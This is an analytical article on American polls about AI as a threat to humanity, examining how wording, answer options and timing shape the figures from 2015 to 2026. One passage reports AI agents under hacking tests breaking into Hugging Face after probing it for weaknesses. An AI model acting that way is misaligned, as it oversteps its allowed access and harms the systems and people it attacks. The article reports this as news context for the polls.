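Morning Consult's own article on the poll, *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots* (2017), left out the 50% figure. It opened by saying that people feared the abstract threat of AI outpacing humans less than tangible things like robot surgeons. That is debatable, because 57% of respondents said they would be less likely to support AI research if it could lead to machines smart enough to control humans, compared with 51% if it could lead to mass unemployment.

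### A third in 2018, or more than half

A year later, Brookings (2018), a Washington think tank, got a seemingly very different answer. From 9 to 11 May 2018, it asked 1,535 adult internet users whether AI represents a threat to human beings. 32% said it did, 24% said it didn't, and 44% didn't know or gave no answer.

The claim is milder than Morning Consult's, since even a self-driving car with bad brakes is a threat to human beings. Brookings nonetheless wrote in its summary that 32% saw a threat "to humanity". Fewer people accepted this claim than Morning Consult's, although a milder claim would be expected to get more agreement, mostly because more people answered "don't know". Among people who gave an opinion, 57% saw a threat (32/56), compared with 62% in the Morning Consult poll (50/81).

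The political analyst Scott Rasmussen also found 57% in April 2019, in a poll of registered voters that seems to have counted nobody as undecided. KREM, a television station in Spokane, Washington, reported that 57% of 1,004 voters believed AI was a threat to the human race and presented this as growing fear. The share had risen 3 points since the previous November, according to *57% of voters believe that Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) is threat* (2019), a repost of the original release. A 3-point change between two samples of about 1,000 is within the margin of error. Only 16% of the voters considered the threat very serious.

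| Poll | Alarmed answer | Gave it | Rejected it | No opinion | Alarmed, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, 2015 | Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% | 31% | 19% | 62% |
| Brookings, 2018 | AI is a threat to human beings | 32% | 24% | 44% | 57% |
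| Rasmussen, 2019 | AI is at least somewhat of a threat to the human race | 57% | 43% | none reported | 57% |

These four rows don't form a trend, since each pollster asked a different question and two left out part of the adult population. But they do show that years before most Americans had used a chatbot, roughly half or more of those who gave an opinion endorsed a grave statement about AI and humanity. Films may have influenced these answers. Rasmussen's release mentioned *The Matrix*, and a retired IBM executive told Morning Consult in 2017 that most people's view of the issue was shaped by Hollywood or science fiction.

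The rise Monmouth found could therefore have happened at any time in the eight years between its polls. ChatGPT may have caused all of it in the last two months, or worry may already have reached 55% by 2019. The Rasmussen result makes an early rise plausible, but he asked people to judge a threat rather than how worried they were, so his result can't show when worry rose.

Far fewer people expected a disaster. In June 2018, a month after the Brookings survey, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at the University of Oxford, had YouGov survey 2,000 American adults. It asked them what would follow from machines able to do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. According to AI Impacts, 12% expected the result to be extremely bad, a category that explicitly included human extinction, and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance. The 12% is the closest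 thing to a count of people who expected catastrophe before ChatGPT, though it includes people who had in mind something short of extinction.

A September 2021 poll found that alarm about AI and approval of it were both common. Morning Consult interviewed 2,200 adults for the Stevens Institute of Technology, a university in New Jersey. According to AI Impacts' summary, 51% thought it likely that humans wouldn't be able to control AI. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Despite Concerns that Artificial Intelligence Is a Threat to Democracy* (2021) reported that 48% thought the positives of wider use outweighed the negatives, while 29% thought the reverse. So at least 22% of respondents (51 − 29) thought humans were likely to be unable to control AI but didn't think its negatives outweighed its positives.

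### The end of the series

Monmouth closed its polling institute in 2025, so the series ends with two polls. The reports were still on the university's website in January 2026, so anyone can reuse the question.

The closest equivalent to a third Monmouth poll is a July 2023 YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for caution in AI development. It asked voters how concerned they were about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) gives the sample as 1,001 voters, interviewed online. In total, 76% were at least somewhat concerned (24% extremely, 19% very and 33% somewhat). The 21-point difference from Monmouth's result six months earlier can't be read as a rise in concern, because the institute polled voters instead of all adults, did so online, and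 offered three degrees of concern where Monmouth had offered two.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reuses Monmouth's question about how much people have heard about AI and credits Monmouth for it. It reports that 30% had heard "a lot", compared with 35% in Monmouth's January 2023 poll. Americans had surely not heard less about AI by the summer of 2025. The Maryland researchers had added a fourth answer, "some", between "a lot" and "a little", and 39% of respondents chose it.

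## What have other media pollsters found, up to autumn 2026?

Quinnipiac asked Americans about AI and humanity in May 2023 and again, with different wording, in September 2026. YouGov asked its own question for Yahoo News in October 2025, and the full topline results are in Yahoo/YouGov (2025). The London firm Public First asked another question for the political news outlet Politico in mid-September 2026.

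| Poll | Dates | Adults and method | What respondents judged | Full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Released 24 May 2023 | 1,819, telephone | Whether AI poses a danger to humanity or will benefit it | Danger 54%, benefit 31%, neither answer 15% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23 to 27 October 2025 | 1,770, online | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | Very likely 20%, somewhat 34%, not very 32%, not at all 14% |
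| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, small 15%, none 7%, no answer 15% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | National sample, telephone | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11%, no answer 2% |

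A majority of respondents expressed alarm in every row of the table, and the share is highest in the most recent row. But each row reports a different question, so the table can't show whether alarm grew.

### Danger or benefit in May 2023

Quinnipiac's first question made people choose between danger and benefit, with no option for both, so it measured which way they expected AI to turn out on the whole. Four months earlier, 46% of adults had told Monmouth that AI would do about equal amounts of good and harm. Many people with that view presumably had to choose either danger or benefit in Quinnipiac's poll.

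The question also didn't specify how grave the danger was, so the 54% is closer in meaning to the 52% who agreed in an Ipsos poll that month that AI is bad for humanity than to the 61% who agreed with the statement about humankind's future. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* quotes Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, who described the choice as between "a force for good or a vehicle of destruction". "Destruction" was his word for what the results show, and it is much stronger than "danger".

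Only 24% of respondents with a job were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, less than half the share of all adults who saw AI as a danger to humanity.

Malloy noted that the youngest adults were an exception to the general pessimism, but this doesn't seem to have lasted. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

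Quinnipiac has since repeated the question about jobs. The share of workers who were concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026, according to a list of repeated questions in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The list doesn't include the question about danger and benefit, so we can't tell from it whether the 54% would be higher or lower today.

### Yahoo and YouGov in October 2025

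YouGov's respondents saw five predictions about AI and rated how likely each was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction (shortened) | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 26% | 10% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
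| AI will never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 28% | 11% |
| AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 32% | 14% |

YouGov gives the total for the last prediction as 53% likely and 47% unlikely, with small differences due to rounding. This is the only poll here in which people were asked whether they expected the disaster, so at first sight it is the most alarming.

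The other rows are a reason for doubt. In them, 61% of respondents called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% called it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Someone who believes the first should find it hard to believe the second, but the shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely.

Some of these respondents were probably clicking without much thought. YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, as YouGov (2025) explained for a survey four months earlier, and careless respondents on such panels tend to give the affirmative answer. Others may have been sincere but used "somewhat likely" for anything with a fair chance of happening, say 30% or 40%. A person can give two incompatible predictions a 40% chance each without contradicting themselves.

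On either reading, many of the 34% who called destruction "somewhat likely" don't really expect it. The 20% who called it "very likely" is a better estimate of how many people do, although careless clicking may have inflated that figure too.

The same survey asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, and 47% said mostly negative. So at least 6% of respondents (53 − 47) called the destruction of humanity likely without saying AI's effect would be mostly negative, and it's hard to see how they could have meant both answers literally.

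Only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives. This is easier to reconcile with the 53% because that question set no date, so people may have pictured something long after their deaths.

YouGov offered no "not sure" answer for the predictions, which also raised the total. In a survey from February and March 2026, reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race and 45% were not. That 41% is lower than the 53% who thought AI in particular would probably destroy humanity, but about 14% in the later survey gave no opinion. Among those who did, 48% were concerned (41/86), which is much closer to 53%.

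### Warnings from inside the industry

Politico and Quinnipiac ran their polls in the same month as a burst of news about exactly the danger they asked about.

The Politico poll came out after a summer of incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The press was still covering the break-in in mid-September. On the day The Express Tribune reported the Politico poll, it also published an article about how the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the break-in.

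On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, reports that Coxon had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Around the same time, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

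Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. The New York Times covered the essay on 12 September, and Public First began interviewing for Politico the next day.

### Politico's poll

Public First found that 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a small risk or none. Common Dreams put the 63% figure in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, splits the 22% into 15% who saw a small risk and 7% who saw none.

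There is a majority only if people who answered "moderate" are included. Only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers, "significant" or "almost certain". Sputnik counts everyone who saw any risk at all, which gives 78%.

The 17% who chose "almost certain" are the hardest group to interpret. They may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that there is almost certainly a risk. If they meant the former, about one adult in six expected AI to destroy humanity, close to the 20% who told YouGov in October 2025 that this was very likely. The Politico poll came days after the warnings, but the alarming news doesn't seem to have created a large new group of people convinced of doom. This comparison is rough because the two polls used different scales.

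Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a similar result from just before the summer's incidents. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 for the magazine The Argument, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

The Politico poll's stated margin of error was 2.2 points. That is what the formula gives for a simple random sample of the same size:

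1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,064) = 0.022

Politico's stated margin doesn't account for the precision lost to weighting. The margin in the Yahoo topline is 3.1 points for a slightly smaller sample, which implies a design effect of about 1.8. The true margin for Politico's 63% is probably nearer 3 points, but the result is a majority with either margin.

Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. If about 650 respondents had voted for each, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points, so the difference is probably real. By coincidence, the same two percentages appeared the other way round in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, when Trump's voters were more alarmed. According to Landymore, Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose the "almost certain" answer.

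Politico's poll also asked whether AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it. About half of adults thought they do, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least roughly 13% saw the risk without accepting that the leaders were sincere. Their alarm must have come partly from something other than the leaders' warnings. Some may have been thinking of the agents, and others may have believed for years that AI was a threat.

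An earlier survey by the same firm suggests that opinion had changed a lot since early 2023. In March 2023, Public First asked 2,052 people about seven dangers over the next 50 years. According to AI Impacts, 28% thought there was a real risk that AI could lead to a breakdown in human civilisation, the lowest share for any of the seven. The question was different, and a "real" risk may be a higher bar than a "moderate" one, so the 35-point difference from 2026 doesn't measure how much opinion changed. But the difference is large enough that wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

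### Quinnipiac's 73%

Two weeks after Politico, Quinnipiac published the highest figure of the four, with 73% of respondents very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. "Very concerned" was the most common answer, at 38%, whereas in the Reuters/Ipsos, Monmouth and Yahoo polls more people chose the milder alarmed answer than the stronger one.

Monmouth asked a similar question by telephone in January 2023, and 25% were very worried. The 13-point difference from Quinnipiac's figure is too large to be due to chance. But "concerned" is a milder word than "worried", and Quinnipiac's question described the threat more tentatively, so Quinnipiac would probably have found a higher figure even if both had polled in the same week.

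General unease about AI may also explain much of the 73%. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI in general, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% were very or somewhat concerned. When that many people are already concerned about AI, a question about nearly any serious consequence of it will draw a large majority. In the September poll, more respondents were concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm on their own.

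A CBS News poll published on 18 September found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harming people is far less drastic than causing human extinction, so the poll supports the finding that most Americans distrust autonomous AI but can't confirm the 73% figure.

### Did the news cause the alarm?

The best evidence comes from questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the September warnings. Quinnipiac, for example, has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

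| Quinnipiac release | More good | More harm | No opinion | More harm, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | 38% | 44% | 18% | 54% |
| 30 March 2026 | 34% | 55% | 11% | 62% |
| 30 September 2026 | 34% | 53% | 13% | 61% |

Opinion of AI became more negative in the year to March 2026, then held steady through the summer's incidents and the September warnings. Quinnipiac kept both its question wording and its method. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes the same random dialling and live interviewers in June, so a change of sample can't be hiding a shift in opinion, as it might be in the Ipsos series.

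Other surveys also show that Americans had been turning against AI for at least a year before September's news. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

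But none of these questions is about survival. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone within ten years may be frightened and still expect AI to be useful at work next week. The steady answer on daily life therefore rules out a general collapse in AI's reputation in September, but not a jump in existential fear.

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked about concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

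The 19-point rise among liberals is far too large to be chance. If frightening news alone explained it, conservatives would probably have moved at least a little too, but they didn't. Trump dismissed the warnings, which may have led his supporters to discount them.

It's also likely that much of the liberal rise came before September. In an August 2025 Ipsos poll, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to agree that AI is a risk to humankind's future. In late 2024, a Rutgers survey had found Democrats more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. Democrats therefore seem to have become the warier party around the time Trump returned to office, well before the September news.

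There are also signs of a short-term effect. The Economist and YouGov polled Americans from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported the increase in its title. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap between the parties was much wider than in the Politico poll a few days earlier, perhaps because "very serious" picks out the most worried people, and the parties differ in how many of their supporters are that worried. If so, it's puzzling that Politico's "almost certain" group was evenly split.

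### What happened after the warnings of 2023

Americans' day-to-day worry about AI hardly changed during a similar burst of warnings in the spring of 2023. Rethink Priorities asked people in April, and again in early June, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The share who worried at least "a fair amount" rose from 29% to 32%, according to results listed by AI Impacts. With about 2,400 people in each survey, that rise is barely more than chance would produce.

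In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. YouGov (2023) found 43% in November of that year, in a sample of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that the figure was 36% around the start of December 2024, and 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. The overall fall of 10 points in 20 months is well outside the margin of error, and it happened while AI kept improving.

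It is therefore reasonable to expect some of September 2026's alarm to fade too. But it may last longer, because the 2023 warnings were about systems nobody had built yet, whereas by 2026 AI agents had broken into another company's computers. People also use AI far more than they did in 2023, so they are reminded of it more often.

### One reading in a noisy month

News can raise a poll figure without changing anyone's settled opinion. Most people have several half-formed thoughts about AI, some hopeful and some fearful, and they answer an interviewer from whichever comes to mind first. In the week after a researcher resigns and says that AI could kill everyone, the fearful thoughts come to mind more easily. Two months later, the same person might give a milder answer without feeling that they had changed their mind.

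The timing of the polls makes this worse. Media pollsters tie their questions to current news, so most of their polls on AI and humanity were taken in weeks when people were anxious, and hardly any in ordinary weeks. Even if each figure is accurate for its week, the average will overstate how alarmed Americans usually are.

Quinnipiac's single result can't show how much the resignation changed opinion, and neither can Politico's. If 70% would have told Quinnipiac in August 2026, before the resignation, that they were concerned about human survival, then the news had almost no effect, and the 73% in September reflects an attitude that had built up over years. If the August figure would have been 55%, then about a quarter of those concerned in September had become so within weeks, and many might drift back.

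To tell them apart, Quinnipiac would need to ask the same question again during a month without dramatic AI news. Reinterviewing the people it polled in September would be better still, since that would show how many of them had changed their answers and in which direction. By early December, neither Quinnipiac nor Public First appeared to have published a repeat poll.

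## How much do wording and answer options change the figure?

Asking the same people about AI in several ways can show how wording affects their answers. Public First (2023) did this in an online survey of 2,052 people from 8 to 19 March 2023. The London firm's tables give the population as US adults, although one of the survey's statements mentions "public services like the NHS".

| Question (shortened) | Answers |
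|---|---|
| How worried are you about dangers AI might cause in the next fifty years? | Very 22%, somewhat 34%, not very 26%, not at all 10%, don't know 8% |
| Which of these seven dangers carry a real risk of a breakdown in human civilization in the next fifty years? | 28% ticked AI |
| Which of these seven risks from advanced AI are the most important? (Up to three) | 30% picked an AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation |
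| What is the risk that an advanced AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years? | Median of 1 in 100, among those who gave an estimate |

A journalist could have used this one survey to report that most Americans were worried about AI (56%), that about a quarter saw a real risk to civilisation, or that the typical estimate of extinction risk was 1%.

Part of the gap arises because "dangers AI might cause" includes lost jobs as well as risks to civilisation. At least 28% of respondents (56 − 28) were worried about AI but didn't tick it as a risk to civilisation, which is at least half of those who were worried.

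The 28% may be somewhat too low, because people in a hurry tend to tick a few boxes and move on. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* says the Center generally avoids lists of this kind because it has found that people answer more accurately when they must choose an answer for each entry. The figure could also be too high, since 29% ticked an asteroid strike, and some respondents may have ticked any scenario that was familiar from disaster films.

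### Agreeing with a statement

The best evidence on acquiescence comes from split-sample experiments, in which a pollster divides a sample at random and gives each half a different version of a question. Any difference between the halves too large to be chance must come from the wording.

The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, ran a question-form experiment in 1974. Interviewers asked half the sample whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. They asked the other half to choose whether men are better suited, men and women are equally suited, or women are better suited. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the results in a 1981 book, and the survey repeated the experiment in 1982. The figures below are from *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988).

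| Respondents | Agreed that men are better suited | Chose "men" when offered alternatives | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1974 | 47% | 33% | 14 |
| All, 1982 | 38% | 24% | 13 |
| Less than 12 years of schooling, 1982 | 55% | 33% | 22 |
| More than 12 years of schooling, 1982 | 24% | 20% | 4 |

Acquiescence may not explain the whole difference. The longer version also mentioned that men and women might be equally suited, a possibility that some people who agreed with the shorter version may not have considered. Either way, a claim gets more support when the pollster doesn't mention an alternative.

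Pew ran a similar experiment on one of its regular questions about values. The forced choice gave a very different overall result and a different pattern by education. Pew's polls on military strength show how large such a gap might be. Around 2007, 49% agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. In 2019, when people had to choose between military strength and good diplomacy, only 26% chose strength, according to *In a Politically Polarized Era, Sharp Divides in Both Partisan Coalitions*. But agreement had already fallen 13 points between 2002 and 2007, so a real change in opinion could account for much of the 23-point gap.

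Suppose that acquiescence affected the Reuters/Ipsos statement on humankind's future as much as it affected the one on women in politics. A forced choice in May 2023 would then have moved 14 points from one side to the other:

61 − 14 = 47 and 22 + 14 = 36

The majority would have disappeared, though alarmed respondents would still have outnumbered the others. This only illustrates how large the effect could be. People are more likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content when an interviewer is present, as one was in the General Social Survey, whereas Ipsos's respondents answered alone on a screen. But Ipsos probably had more careless respondents, because its sample was almost certainly opt-in.

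A forced choice doesn't always lower the figure. In July 2023, the Harris Poll asked registered voters to choose between saying that AI is potentially dangerous and saying that fears of it are overblown. According to AI Impacts' list, 74% chose the first option, a higher share than agreed with Ipsos's much graver statement. That option was so mild that almost anyone could accept it, while the alternative required respondents to dismiss other people's fears.

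Pollsters who want to keep the agree-disagree format can measure acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Let *a* be the share who agree with anything, and *p* the share of everyone else who really think AI endangers humankind. Leaving aside people with no opinion, agreement with the two statements will be

*a* + (1 − *a*)*p* and *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

Suppose some people agree with any statement, and everyone else agrees with either a statement or its opposite, but not both. The percentages agreeing with the two statements then add up to more than 100%, and the excess is the share who agree with anything. If 61% agreed that AI endangers humankind and 49% agreed that it doesn't, 10% would be agreeing with anything, and about 57% of the rest would think AI endangers humankind.

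Acquiescence is a particular problem for dramatic claims that people haven't thought much about. Hill and Roberts argue in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* that it makes conspiracy theories look more popular than they are. The statement that AI may put humankind's future at risk also gives respondents a single alarming claim to accept or reject, although it isn't a conspiracy theory.

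Many survey researchers therefore prefer to ask directly how likely or how worrying something is, though the case for this is incomplete. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) notes that researchers had documented acquiescence for more than fifty years but had hardly tested whether direct questions get better answers.

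### Opinions made up on the spot

Studies of American voters in the 1950s found that many had limited and muddled political ideas, as *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) recounts. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse showed how this affects polls, using interviews in which the same people had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people changed sides, often more than once, that only a small group seemed to have firm opinions, while everyone else seemed to answer at random. The totals hardly moved because the changes cancelled out.

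A steady percentage doesn't prove that individuals have steady opinions. Ipsos asked different people in 2023 and 2025, so nobody can tell from its two totals how many would have given the same answer both times.

People also give opinions on things that don't exist. In experiments published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

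In 1974, the General Social Survey tested such an invitation on a real issue. Interviewers asked whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. When they added "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?", the share answering "don't know" rose from 7% to 29%. Among everyone else, the share who thought the courts not harsh enough was about the same in both versions, at roughly 84% and 85%.

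If questions about AI work the same way, a "don't know" option will lower the headline figure without changing the ratio of agreement to disagreement. Ipsos's 61% would then have been about 73% without the option, because that is the share who agreed among people who gave an opinion.

The figure also depends on how a writer counts undecided respondents. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* added them to those who agreed in the Ipsos poll, to get 78% who thought AI a potential threat "or are not willing to say otherwise". Adding them instead to those who disagreed gives 39% who rejected the threat or weren't willing to accept it.

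Public First asked respondents how familiar they were with several terms, including "Panagosha", which seems to be a made-up word. 79% said they had never heard of it, 7% said they had, and another 5% said they could explain what it was. Some of that 12% may have misremembered, but others were probably clicking carelessly.

The pattern by education supports carelessness as an explanation. In experiments with fictitious issues, better-educated people were more likely to admit that they didn't know. But in the Public First survey, 19% of graduates claimed to have heard of Panagosha, compared with 7% of everyone else. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz et al., 2025) describes a similar reversal, in which people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce the most, and presents it as a warning about poor-quality survey data.

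The people who claimed to know Panagosha stayed in Public First's sample. The published totals don't show how they answered on AI, but they do show how much difference removing them could make. If all 12% were also worried about AI, the share worried among the remaining 88% would be

(56 − 12)/88 = 50%

and if none of them were, it would be 64% (56/88). The finding that about half or more were worried is therefore fairly safe. The finding that 14% put the risk of extinction at one in two or higher is not, because in the worst case only 2% of the remaining sample would have given that answer ((14 − 12)/88).

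Pollsters can ask a trap question about an invented term and discard responses from anyone who claims to know it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that trap questions improved opt-in data somewhat, but none of the methods it tried fully fixed the data.

Public First asked respondents for the most important potential *benefits* of advanced AI, but its tables show the list of *risks* beneath that question, apparently because of a mistake in the questionnaire. If respondents saw that list, 17% chose an AI trying to take over or destroy human civilization as one of the main benefits, and 29% chose rising unemployment. Only 39% answered "don't know" or "none of the above". Most of the others probably either hadn't read the question closely or noticed the mistake and guessed what the pollster meant. Both habits would also lead people to skip over the qualifications in a long statement about AI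 and humankind.

### "Could", with no date

Most of the widely reported questions ask what AI "could" do, and people with very different expectations can agree that something could happen. Adding a scale doesn't solve this if "could" stays in the question. In July 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked voters how likely it was that AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event". According to AI Impacts, 28% answered "extremely likely". Some of them presumably expected a catastrophe, but someone who was certain that one was possible, and equally certain that it would never happen, could have given the same answer. Politico's question about the risk that AI "could" destroy humanity has the same flaw.

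To find out how many points "could" adds, a pollster would have to give half a sample the same question with "will".

The effect of leaving out a date is easier to measure. In the Rethink Priorities survey of April 2023, the share of respondents who thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely more than doubled when the period went from 10 years to 50. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 people that month, 18% thought the end of the human race from any cause was at least somewhat likely within a decade, and 51% thought so for within a millennium.

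None of the main media polls on AI and humanity set a time limit. Adding "in your lifetime" would probably lower their figures a good deal.

### Where the scale divides people

A headline figure that combines "very" and "somewhat" concerned depends heavily on how many people choose "somewhat". Rethink Priorities pointed out that when people are asked how concerned they are about AI ending the human race, they may be rating how likely it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks it is unlikely but would be the worst thing that could happen might choose "somewhat concerned" as a compromise.

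When Fox News asked registered voters in May 2023 how concerned they were about AI, it didn't offer "somewhat" as an answer. AI Impacts lists the results as 25% extremely concerned, 31% very, 34% not very and 8% not at all, which makes 56% concerned. Ipsos found 68% concerned that month. A Morning Consult poll for Axios that August found 66%, of whom more than half were only "somewhat" concerned. The samples and questions differed, but part of the gap is probably due to mildly concerned people in the Fox poll who chose "not very" because they couldn't choose "somewhat".

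The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's scales had the opposite bias. They offered three answers that expressed worry and only one that didn't ("not at all"). Someone who was slightly worried had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all", which helps explain the institute's 76% figure for the threat to the human race.

The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 86% of voters believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. That total also includes people who answered "somewhat likely", who made up 33% of voters. Without them, it would be 53%.

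### What came earlier in the questionnaire

Earlier questions affect later answers by putting ideas in people's minds. In December 2008, Pew Research Center asked whether people were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. When this question came first, 78% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 88% when it came straight after a question about President George W. Bush's performance.

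YouGov ran the most direct test for AI in April 2023, after critics objected to its first poll. Respondents to the first poll had read about an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" just before saying how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. In the second, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about extinction before mentioning the letter, listed AI with eight other possible causes, and let respondents answer that AI *couldn't* end humanity, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

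This is evidence that the first result didn't depend on the warning. But YouGov changed several things at once, and the effects of those changes may have cancelled out. For example, asking about the letter later should have lowered concern, while a long list of ways to die may have raised it.

In the second poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before naming any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. At least 23% of respondents (66 − 43) were therefore concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but not about the human race ending, which makes no sense if taken literally. Naming a cause gives people something to picture, which raises their concern. A question that names AI probably also finds more concern than people would express without the prompt.

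YouGov also randomly assigned respondents in the second sample to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the open letter's warning, and 60% with both the warning and a reply from critics. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. But with only about 330 people per version, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

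The timing and setting of a question can matter more than its wording. YouGov's first poll, taken just after the letter came out, used the version with only the warning, and 69% supported a pause. When the same wording was used days later, 61% supported one.

In the summer of 2023, three pollsters also asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three quoted the same sentence, but agreement was 55% for YouGov, 59% for Rethink Priorities and 70% for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, according to AI Impacts' list. The institute polled voters instead of all adults, and its questionnaire contained many other questions about AI's dangers.

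### Asking for a number

Asking for a probability avoids the vagueness of "somewhat" and "could", but it creates other problems, as the full answers to Public First's question about extinction show.

| Risk of extinction from AI within a hundred years | Share of all respondents | Running total, among those who gave an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 63% |
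| 1 in 10 | 12% | 80% |
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 90% |
| Over 1 in 2 | 7% | 100% |
| Don't know | 28% | |

The median, the answer at which the running total passes 50%, is 1 in 100. It would have been 1 in 1,000 if another 2% or 3% of those who gave an estimate had chosen one of the two lowest answers.

If we count "over 1 in 2" as 75%, the average is about 14%, and nearly all of that comes from respondents who answered 1 in 2 or higher. A reporter could call either 1% or 14% the public's estimate.

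The options probably influenced the answers too. Half of them were 1% or lower, and people who are unsure what answer is reasonable often take the options as a guide and choose one near the middle. There was no zero, so people who thought extinction impossible had to pick 1 in 10,000 or "don't know". When Rethink Priorities asked in June 2023 for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 15%, according to AI Impacts. That is 15 times Public First's figure for a slightly shorter period. The way the two pollsters collected the numbers is a more likely explanation for the gap than the Center for AI Safety's warning, which had appeared only days earlier and is unlikely to have raised the typical American's estimate fifteenfold.

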